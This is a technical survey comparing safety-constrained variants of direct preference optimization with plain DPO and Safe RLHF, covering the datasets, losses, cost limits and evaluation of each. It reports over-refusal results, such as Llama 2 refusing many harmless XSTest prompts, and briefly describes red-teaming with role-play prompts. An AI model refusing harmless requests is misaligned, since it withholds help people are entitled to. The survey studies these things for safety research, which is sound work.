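# Safety-constrained variants of direct preference optimization compared with plain DPO

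## Mixed safety data, plain DPO and what is being compared

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where an annotator has marked one answer as better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and has been fine-tuned on example answers to follow instructions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding single-turn dialogue.

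A single label for which answer is "better" cannot record both helpfulness and harm. If someone asks how to make a drug, a full recipe is helpful to that person but harmful in its effects. Several research groups have therefore built safety into DPO, producing C-DPO, CAN, MODPO, SACPO and SafeDPO. All of these methods aim for a model that gives fewer harmful answers and stays nearly as helpful. The natural baseline is plain DPO, the original loss with no safety term. Other important comparisons are Safe RLHF, an older and more complex method that pursues the same aim with reinforcement learning, and models that developers have simply trained to refuse.

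### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("loser"). Learning from such pairs requires some assumption about how annotators choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

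$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probability unchanged because it depends only on the difference between rewards.

This report uses one invented example for all the methods, a risky prompt with two answers. Answer A is unsafe, with reward 2.0 and cost +3, where cost measures harmfulness and anything above zero is unsafe. Answer B is safe, with reward 0.5 and cost −2. Annotators judge A more helpful. This is the likely result under the Bradley-Terry model, which gives A an 82 per cent chance of winning on helpfulness because its reward is 1.5 higher.

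RLHF uses the rewards to train the language model, but with a brake. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model that training starts from. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the trained model's answers differ from the reference model's, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could move towards answers on which the reward scores are no longer accurate, or give only a few high-scoring answers.

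This objective has an exact solution. The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$ the best model gives A about 4.5 times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 3.3 million, and nothing much remains of the reference model's readiness to give the safe answer.

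Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and putting that into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains depends only on how much likelier training has made each answer than it was at the start, which a log-ratio records:

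$$g_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A single labelled pair contributes

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big),$$

and the DPO loss is the average of this quantity over all the labelled pairs. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward. The loss falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$ by the same weight, and the weight is larger when the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round.

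Because the loss depends only on the gap between the answers, the gap can also widen while both answers become less likely. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that the probability of preferred answers fell markedly when they trained Gemma-2 with DPO, and again with SafeDPO. Pushing a model away from an unsafe answer therefore does not necessarily move it toward the safe answer in the data. The probability may instead go to an answer that no annotator has seen.

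### The safety data

Most of the comparisons draw on datasets from one group at Peking University, whose labelling scheme is described in *BeaverTails* (2023). Ji, Liu and colleagues took questions that earlier researchers had written to provoke harmful replies and had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, write several answers to each. Crowdworkers first marked each question and answer together as safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that the pair posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as drugs, violence or self-harm. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking reflects how well an answer deals with the question, whatever its consequences, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine rank high. The harmlessness ranking places every safe answer above every unsafe one.

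BeaverTails has a smaller release of 30,207 question-answer pairs on 7,774 prompts, and a larger one of 333,963 pairs. Annotators marked 57 per cent of the pairs in the smaller release unsafe. In the larger release, annotators who labelled the same item agreed on whether it was safe 82 per cent of the time, but agreed on helpfulness only 62 per cent of the time and on harmlessness 61 per cent. Random choices between two answers would agree half the time. The safety label is therefore the most consistent of the three, and users of plain DPO can build preference pairs from it.

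PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the usual training and test set for the methods compared here, has the same three labels. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each has a prompt, two answers, a mark for the more helpful answer, a mark for the safer one, and a safe-or-unsafe flag on each answer. Figures for this dataset are not interchangeable with those for a later, much larger one with nearly the same name. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the later dataset, which has 166,800 preference pairs on 44,600 prompts, with 19 harm categories and three severity levels.

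Such data are mixed safety data because the more helpful answer may be the unsafe one. Some pairs have two safe answers, some have two unsafe answers, and some have one of each, in which case either answer may be more helpful. The pair A and B has one of each. So does an example in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), where a user asks how to become a serial killer. The complete, well-organised reply is preferred for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness.

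The proportions matter because the answer labelled "safer" may still be unsafe. When both answers are unsafe, plain DPO trained on the harmlessness label raises the probability of a harmful answer relative to a worse one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini rated the preferred answer unsafe in 82 per cent of 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Only 16 per cent of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. The share of safe-unsafe pairs looks similar in a release of over 300,000 pairs, from which *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) kept 51,166 such pairs to train a safety scorer. Including the remaining pairs had made the scorer worse, because their two answers differed too little in safety. Neither count is for the 30K set, and the 82 per cent comes from a single model, whose ratings may have been stricter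 than the annotators'. Still, anyone who trains on the "safer" label without checking the safety flags may be training largely on harmful answers.

### One loss, several baselines

When plain DPO is trained on the same pair, A and B, the result depends on the labels. Helpfulness labels mark A as preferred, so training makes the unsafe answer more likely relative to the safe one, while harmlessness labels mark B as preferred and have the opposite effect. At the first step, when the trained model still equals the reference model, the two updates are equal in size and opposite in direction. If the data contained the pair twice, once with each label, the loss would be lowest at a gap of zero, so training would not move the model away from the reference model.

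Nothing else about the answers enters the loss. Whether answer A has a cost of +3 or +30 makes no difference unless someone used the cost to decide the label. The claim that a method "beats DPO" therefore means little unless the reader knows which labels DPO was trained on. Kim and colleagues make the choice of labels explicit by training three versions of DPO. DPO-HELPFUL uses the helpfulness labels, DPO-HARMLESS uses the harmlessness labels, and DPO-SAFEBETTER uses the helpfulness labels but only for pairs whose preferred answer is safe.

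| Kind of pair | DPO-HELPFUL favours | DPO-HARMLESS favours | DPO-SAFEBETTER favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | the more helpful answer | the answer ranked safer | the more helpful answer |
| Both unsafe | the more helpful answer | the less harmful answer | (pair dropped) |
| Safe-unsafe, safe answer more helpful | the safe answer | the safe answer | the safe answer |
| Safe-unsafe, unsafe answer more helpful (A and B) | the unsafe answer | the safe answer | (pair dropped) |

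Cherednichenko and Klypa built their plain-DPO pairs from the safe-or-unsafe flags, but one could also keep the helpfulness labels and reverse them only where the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. SafeDPO makes this swap before training and also discards every pair in which both answers are unsafe. A user of plain DPO could do both in a few lines of code. Each comparison therefore leaves open whether a variant's gain comes from its constraint or from its labels, and the table above lacks a column that may be needed to answer this.

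### Two forms of the safety constraint

Adding safety to the objective requires a measure of harm alongside the reward. Dai and colleagues used the Peking University labels to train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe flags. Rankings alone would determine only differences in cost between answers, as they do for reward. The flags supply a zero point, because the cost model's training loss penalises unsafe answers with a cost below zero and safe answers with a cost above it. In effect, the loss compares each answer with an imaginary one on the borderline between safe and unsafe. The cost model gives answer A a 95 per cent chance of being worse than borderline, and answer B a 12 per cent chance.

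With a cost $c(x,y)$ in hand, the safety problem is to maximise reward, less the KL penalty, subject to a limit on cost. The stricter version bans every unsafe answer:

$$c(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ that the model can give.}$$

The looser version limits only the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \hat{C},$$

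where $\hat{C}$ is a number that the developer chooses. Dai and colleagues wrote down the ban as their real goal and then trained for the average, because reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee the safety of every possible answer. C-DPO, CAN and SACPO also work with the average. Kim and colleagues went back to the ban.

A limit on average cost can be much weaker than a ban on unsafe answers. Suppose a model can give only A or B, and ignore the KL penalty. If it gives A with probability $p$, its average cost is $3p - 2(1-p) = 5p - 2$. A limit of zero allows $p$ to be as high as 0.4, and since A has the higher reward, the optimum is to give this unsafe answer 40 per cent of the time. The ban sets $p$ to zero, and the average reward drops from 1.1 to 0.5. Averaging over prompts loosens the limit further. If we add an equally common innocent prompt on which every answer costs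 −4, the model can give A every time on the first prompt and still meet the limit. A developer can tighten the limit, and at $\hat{C} = -1.5$ the first example allows A only 10 per cent of the time, but the right number depends on the mix of prompts and the scale of the cost model.

The ban uses only the sign of the cost, so safe-or-unsafe flags are enough to define it. Its ideal solution gives unsafe answers probability zero and otherwise looks like the DPO solution, provided the reference model can give at least one safe answer, such as a refusal, to every prompt. A real model trained on about 27,000 pairs has no such guarantee. The average limit needs actual cost values or a weight that stands in for them, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how much cost counts against reward. Safe RLHF adjusts $\lambda$ during training using PPO-Lagrangian.

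### What the comparisons measure

The harmless ratio is the share of a model's answers that a judge scores as safe. Kim and colleagues compute it twice, first with the cost model from the Safe RLHF project, counting answers with a cost of zero or less, and then with GPT-4, counting answers that score above five on a scale from 0 to 10. Some papers also report average harmlessness, the mean cost with its sign reversed, which can improve when safe answers become safer, even if there are just as many unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues found that their unified version of the cost model, trained on data from all their rounds, matched the human safe-or-unsafe label on 86 per cent of test items. A lead of two or three points in harmless ratio may therefore reflect the judge's errors as much as a real difference between models.

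Helpfulness scores usually come from a reward model. Because rewards have no natural zero, Kim and colleagues rescale them so that the supervised fine-tuned model scores 0 and DPO-HELPFUL scores 10. A method that scores 5 has made half of DPO-HELPFUL's gain, but the score has no meaning outside that experiment. A model will probably also lose points as it becomes safer, because BeaverTails-style labels rate a good answer to a harmful prompt, such as a recipe for methamphetamine, as helpful. Other papers use win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, but different judges sometimes rank the models differently.

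Attack success rate is the percentage of malicious prompts that draw an unsafe answer, so lower is better. Cherednichenko and Klypa measure it on four prompt sets, including HarmBench (450 prompts) and AdvBench (500). The rate does not measure the quality of the answers. When they trained a model using plain DPO with $\beta$ as low as 0.01, its output broke down so badly that its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety.

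A model that refuses everything has a perfect harmless ratio and an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including questions about where to buy a can of coke, how to gut a fish and how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The paper distinguishes full refusals from partial ones, which mix refusal with an answer. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22 per cent. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with the most dangerous requests.

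OR-Bench has the same purpose but is larger, with some 81,000 prompts, from which Cherednichenko and Klypa take a hard subset of 1,320. Differences in over-refusal rates are less certain on smaller tests. Cherednichenko and Klypa use only 100 of the XSTest prompts, so an over-refusal rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about six points either way. With all 250 prompts, the margin would be nearly four points. Papers also differ in how they count refusals. Kim and colleagues use GPT-5.1 to label refusals as partial or full and add the two together, whereas Röttger and colleagues had two people read every answer.

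### Three questions for each case

The published comparisons use different data, judges and model sizes, so few of their numbers are directly comparable.

1. *Did plain DPO get equally good labels?* If a variant trains on B over A while its baseline trains on A over B, the result mixes the effect of a new loss with the effect of a new label. The fair baseline runs the original loss on the very pairs that the variant used.

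2. *Was the judge independent of training?* A method that takes its labels from a cost model, and then its marks from the same model or from one fitted to the same annotations, can gain by learning that model's mistakes. People, or a judge with a different origin, offer a better check, though they may mean something else by "helpful".

3. *Did anyone get the same result again?* The strongest repetition is a fresh training run by another group on another base model. Kim and colleagues did less than that for SACPO, whose published models they downloaded and put through their own evaluation. That tests whether the finished models hold up under a new judge, and leaves open whether the recipe would work a second time.

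## Safe RLHF with PPO-Lagrangian

The safety-constrained DPO variants are designed to match Safe RLHF with less computation. Dai and colleagues developed Safe RLHF in 2023 by adding a cost model and an adjustable safety weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, to ordinary RLHF. Its training algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, combines λ with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a model in small steps. Unlike DPO, which learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, Safe RLHF learns from answers that the model generates during training.

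### How training works

Dai and colleagues first trained the reward model and the cost model. They started both from LLaMA-7B, which is the same size as the language model they wanted to train, and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single number. They then kept both models fixed while training the language model.

The language model receives a batch of prompts and writes two answers to each. The reward and cost models score every finished answer. Two other networks, the critics, predict those scores from the unfinished text. PPO makes a token (a word or part of a word) more likely if it led to a better score than the critics predicted, and less likely if the score was worse. It also limits each step, so changing a token's probability by more than 10 per cent brings no further gain.

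Leaving aside the KL penalty, the score for an answer is

$$\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{1+\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the updates from growing as $\lambda$ grows. Dai and colleagues subtract half of the KL penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost, so after the division the penalty has the same strength at every $\lambda$.

For the pair A and B, the numerator is $2.0 - 3\lambda$ for the unsafe answer and $0.5 + 2\lambda$ for the safe one. The two are equal when $\lambda = 0.3$.

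| λ | Answer A (unsafe) | Answer B (safe) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | neither |
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.5 | B |

Once λ exceeds 0.3, PPO pushes the model towards B, as plain DPO does when the label favours B.

The last step in the cycle updates λ. The algorithm keeps a moving average of recent costs, $\bar{c}$, compares it with the limit $\hat{C}$, and sets

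$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{c} - \hat{C}),$$

where α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. If the model gives A and B equally often, the average cost is +0.5. With a limit of zero and the first-round settings (λ = 1 and α = 0.01), one update raises λ by about 0.5 per cent.

If training used only this pair and no KL penalty, λ would move towards 0.3. When λ is below 0.3, A becomes more common, which pushes the average cost above zero and makes λ rise. When λ is above 0.3, the reverse happens. These effects balance when the model gives A 40 per cent of the time, which is the most that a limit of zero on the average cost allows.

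### The 2023 experiment

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times, starting from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model generated three to six answers per prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running PPO-Lagrangian. From the second round on, the researchers also did red-teaming. They tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by using role-play or asking for the advantages of something harmful, and added the successful prompts to the training set. They also tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3.

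On a purpose-built set of test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of answers from the first model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent from the final model, Beaver-v3. Dai and colleagues also converted pairwise judgements into Elo scores. Human judges put Beaver-v3 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

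In a side experiment, crowdworkers gave each pair of first-round answers a single overall preference, and the researchers ran ordinary RLHF on those labels. Helpfulness improved markedly, but harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 62 per cent of the single-preference labels, compared with 69 per cent for separate helpfulness labels and 67 per cent for safety labels. Some of Safe RLHF's gain may therefore come from cleaner labels, but the experiment also removed the cost model and the constraint, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels.

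The other experiment kept both models but fixed the weight on cost at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B. This is the paper's most direct evidence for adjusting λ during training. In theory, though, a well-chosen fixed weight should do equally well, because the best model under the constraint also maximises reward minus some fixed multiple of cost. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap.

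The drop to 2.45 per cent is now mainly of historical interest. Alpaca-7B dates from early 2023 and had much room for improvement. Three rounds of new prompts, new labels and red-teaming also contributed to the drop. A DPO variant trained once on a fixed dataset does not get these additions. Dai and colleagues did not include DPO among their baselines.

### Safe RLHF as someone else's baseline

Kim and colleagues later made that comparison under more equal conditions. They ran the official Safe RLHF code with its published settings, except for the batch size, and started both it and SafeDPO from the same Alpaca-7B model fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They ran each method with three random seeds.

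| Measure | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reward, three seeds | 3.25 ± 0.54 | 4.38 ± 0.11 |
| Cost, three seeds (lower is safer) | −2.66 ± 0.63 | −6.23 ± 0.13 |
| Harmless ratio, main run, by cost model | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Safe answers, by human raters | 93.2% | 94.3% |
| Helpful answers, by human raters | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Training time | 35,200 s | 1,388 s |

The ± figures are standard errors. The gap in cost is about 5.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few runs. The gap in reward is only about twice its standard error, which is inconclusive with three runs per method. Safe RLHF's results also varied much more between runs, with standard errors about five times as large as SafeDPO's. Its reward in Kim and colleagues' main experiment was 4.23, almost one point above its average over the three seeds, so a single run is not a reliable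 measure of how Safe RLHF performs.

The human raters saw hardly any difference. Five people rated two answers from each model to each of 100 test questions. The gap in safety was about one percentage point, which is well within sampling error. SafeDPO's lower average cost may partly reflect safe answers becoming even safer.

The difference in training time is much clearer. Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, while SafeDPO took 23 minutes. About 94 per cent of Safe RLHF's time went on the PPO stage, where the model keeps generating new answers, and the rest went on training the reward and cost models. PPO-Lagrangian also needs six networks: the language model, the reference model, the reward and cost models, and a critic for each of the last two. SafeDPO needs only the language model and the reference model. A larger batch might speed up PPO somewhat, but it is unlikely to close a 25-fold gap.

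The extra networks also made Kim and colleagues run out of memory, so they cut the batch size to 8. Dai and colleagues had used 16 per GPU and added up the gradients from four or eight batches before each update. If everything else stayed the same, each of Kim and colleagues' updates averaged over half as many answers, which makes the random error in an update about 40 per cent larger. This probably hurts PPO more than DPO, because PPO learns from freshly sampled answers, and the costs of those answers are also used to update λ. The smaller batch may explain part of the variation between seeds.

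Accumulating gradients over twice as many small batches would have restored the original batch size and avoided noisier updates without needing more memory, though training would have taken longer. Kim and colleagues do not mention doing this. In their defence, they also used a batch size of 8 per GPU for SafeDPO and every version of plain DPO, and many users face the same memory limits.

The cost limit may matter more than the batch size. Dai and colleagues set it at zero in their first round. If the rerun used the same value, its average cost of −2.66 was well within the limit, although the cost model used for scoring may have a somewhat different scale from the one used in training. Once a model meets the limit, λ falls and reward counts for more, so training does little to push the cost down to −6. A fairer test would lower the limit until Safe RLHF was as safe as SafeDPO and then compare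 their rewards. Kim and colleagues tried several values of SafeDPO's safety margin but report no such search for Safe RLHF.

The rerun is a reasonable guide to what someone would get from the published code on limited hardware, but weaker evidence of what a well-tuned Safe RLHF could achieve. The ranking also depends on the test. Safe RLHF scores far higher with judges closely related to its own reward and cost models, and it over-refused less than SafeDPO on XSTest.

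### Safety compensation

One objection to the average-cost limit would remain even with better tuning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem called "safety compensation", in which very safe answers offset unsafe ones, as the innocent prompt offset answer A in the earlier example.

Peng and colleagues found that models trained with Safe RLHF can have an average cost well below a limit of zero and still give unsafe answers. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the released Beaver-v1 had an average cost of −12.5, but 9 per cent of its answers had a cost above zero. When they trained Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF themselves, the average was −6.9 and 23 per cent of answers were unsafe. In a separate experiment with five seeds, about a third of the answers in each training batch were still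 unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training.

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the costs above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A safe answer now adds nothing to the penalty, however safe it is. In the running pair, A still scores $2.0 - 3\lambda$ but B scores 0.5 at every λ, so the preference flips at λ = 0.5 instead of 0.3. If the model gives A with probability $p$, the average penalised cost is $3p$, which is zero only if the model never gives A. Here λ never falls, and it rises until it reaches a cap or unsafe answers stop appearing.

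| Starting model | Training | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | fine-tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The cost model that produced the third column had also guided the training, so GPT-4o's verdicts are the better evidence. GPT-4o judged a different and mostly riskier set of about 500 prompts, so the two columns are not directly comparable. RePO leads in both, but the change to the penalty may not be the only reason. On Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared their model with the released Beaver-v1, which was trained with different settings. On Llama 3.2-3B, they gave RePO 2.5 times Safe RLHF's learning rate. Their prompts also focus on harmful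 or sensitive requests, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalise only positive values, but they take the average first:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \hat{C},\; 0\big).$$

The weight λ stays fixed, which removes one source of instability. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the average cost of the best possible model within any chosen distance of the limit. But the order of the two operations matters a great deal. For A and B, with a limit of zero and any fixed λ above 0.3, the best model still gives the unsafe answer 40 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that their objective controls the average cost, not the cost of each answer, and argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle. Their proof also applies to the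 exact optimum, which PPO may not reach.

They also object to Safe RLHF's cost model. Ranking two safe answers pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one, possibly above zero, which would mark it as unsafe. They found that the model also reacted to alarming words, and it rated a refusal as unsafe when the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They replaced it with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. On 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the old cost model marked 94 as safe and the new classifier marked 786, of which human reviewers confirmed 714. The old model's 94 in 1,000 is surprisingly far below the 89 per cent harmless ratio in Kim and colleagues' rerun, so the prompts or the cut-off for "safe" probably differed.

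In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' model beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness by 677 to 455 and on helpfulness by 602 to 503, with the rest tied. They changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these wins do not show that a fixed penalty is better than an adjustable λ.

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that a model may meet the cost limit on training prompts but exceed it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) proposes HC-RLHF to control that risk. During training, HC-RLHF applies the limit to the average cost plus a margin that grows with the spread of costs. It then tests the finished model on held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.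 Under standard statistical assumptions, and if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, the chance of returning a model that exceeds the limit is at most a level chosen in advance, such as 10 per cent.

In 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit, which is consistent with its 10 per cent guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues report no matching trials for Safe RLHF, but they compared the two methods on Llama 3.2-3B at five limits, with one run each. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. A GPT-4o-mini judge also preferred HC-RLHF's answers on 100 test prompts, by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness. HC-RLHF uses a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm instead of PPO, which may account for some of this lead.

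The guarantee covers only the average cost, so it allows safety compensation. The margin used in training discourages widely spread costs, but the final test can still pass a model that often gives unsafe answers. With 4,000 test prompts like the one behind A and B, a limit of zero and a 10 per cent error rate, a model that gave the unsafe answer 39 per cent of the time would pass. The limit is also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, without the safe-or-unsafe flags that define what a cost of zero means.

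## C-DPO and CAN: relabelling pairs with reward and cost models

C-DPO and CAN keep Safe RLHF's reward and cost models but drop its slowest stage, PPO. They score existing answers with these models, use the scores to label the preferred answer in each pair, and then train with the original DPO loss. Because the loss has no added safety term, the constraint affects training only through the labels, which plain DPO could also use.

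### One round of C-DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed constrained DPO, or C-DPO. It needs a finished reward model and cost model at the outset, and it combines their scores in the same way as Safe RLHF:

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y).$$

Each round begins by putting the two combined scores for a pair into the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that each answer wins. C-DPO draws a new preference label with that probability, does the same for every pair, and runs DPO on the result. The trained model then answers a sample of prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If their average cost is $\bar{c}$ and the limit is $\hat{C}$, the next round uses

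$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,(\bar{c} - \hat{C}),$$

where α is the learning rate, so λ rises and falls for the same reasons as in Safe RLHF. After the last round, C-DPO returns the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit.

The update rule is an example of dual gradient descent. For each λ, the dual function gives the best value any model could reach if each unit of cost above the limit reduced its reward by λ. The λ that minimizes this function solves the constrained problem, and the update moves λ downhill towards it.

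For the running pair, the labels change with λ as follows.

| λ | Score of A (unsafe) | Score of B (safe) | Chance that A gets the "preferred" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 73% |
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 3% |

Suppose the reference model gives only A and B, equally often, and β = 1. After training on many labels drawn this way, the best model gives A as often as A is labelled the preferred response, which is 73 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 3 per cent at λ = 1.

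In their experiment, Liu and colleagues always preferred the answer with the higher combined score instead of drawing labels at random. The preferred answer is therefore always A at λ = 0.1 and always B at λ = 1, with the switch at 0.3. These labels don't show how much higher the winner scored. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, so the model's final behaviour on this pair depends on when training stops. A larger λ should still make the model safer overall, because different pairs switch at different values and more of them will favour the less costly answer. But the proof that DPO on the new labels solves the intended problem applies only to labels drawn at random.

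### The C-DPO experiment

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, then used 15,000 BeaverTails pairs for preference training. They used version 1.0 of the Safe RLHF project's public reward and cost models. They ran 15 rounds with a cost limit of zero, starting at λ = 0.5, and estimated the average cost in each round from four answers to each of 1,000 training prompts. The weight λ settled near 0.4. They report results for that value and for λ = 1, and compare them with the starting model, plain DPO and the released Beaver-v1. Each model gave five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts.

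| Model | Average reward | Average cost (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| Plain DPO | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

The ± figures describe the spread of individual answers. They are not margins of error for the averages.

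The only plain-DPO baseline uses labels from the reward model alone, which makes it C-DPO with λ = 0. Comparing the two isolates the effect of λ, because the starting model, the loss and the source of the labels stay the same. However, the baseline's labels take the least account of safety of any available. Liu and colleagues did not train plain DPO on the harmlessness labels, or on pairs whose preferred answer is safe. Their result therefore shows that labels which take account of cost produce a safer model than labels which ignore it, but not whether the scoring models do better than the annotators' own safety labels.

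The comparison with Safe RLHF is weaker. Liu and colleagues conclude that C-DPO gets much higher rewards than Beaver-v1 under the same constraint, but the two had different starting points. Beaver-v1 was trained from Alpaca-7B, an older model, and the model C-DPO started from already had a higher reward before any preference training (1.78) than Beaver-v1 (0.39). Beaver-v1 was also far below the limit, while C-DPO at λ = 0.4 was only just below it, and a larger safety margin usually lowers reward.

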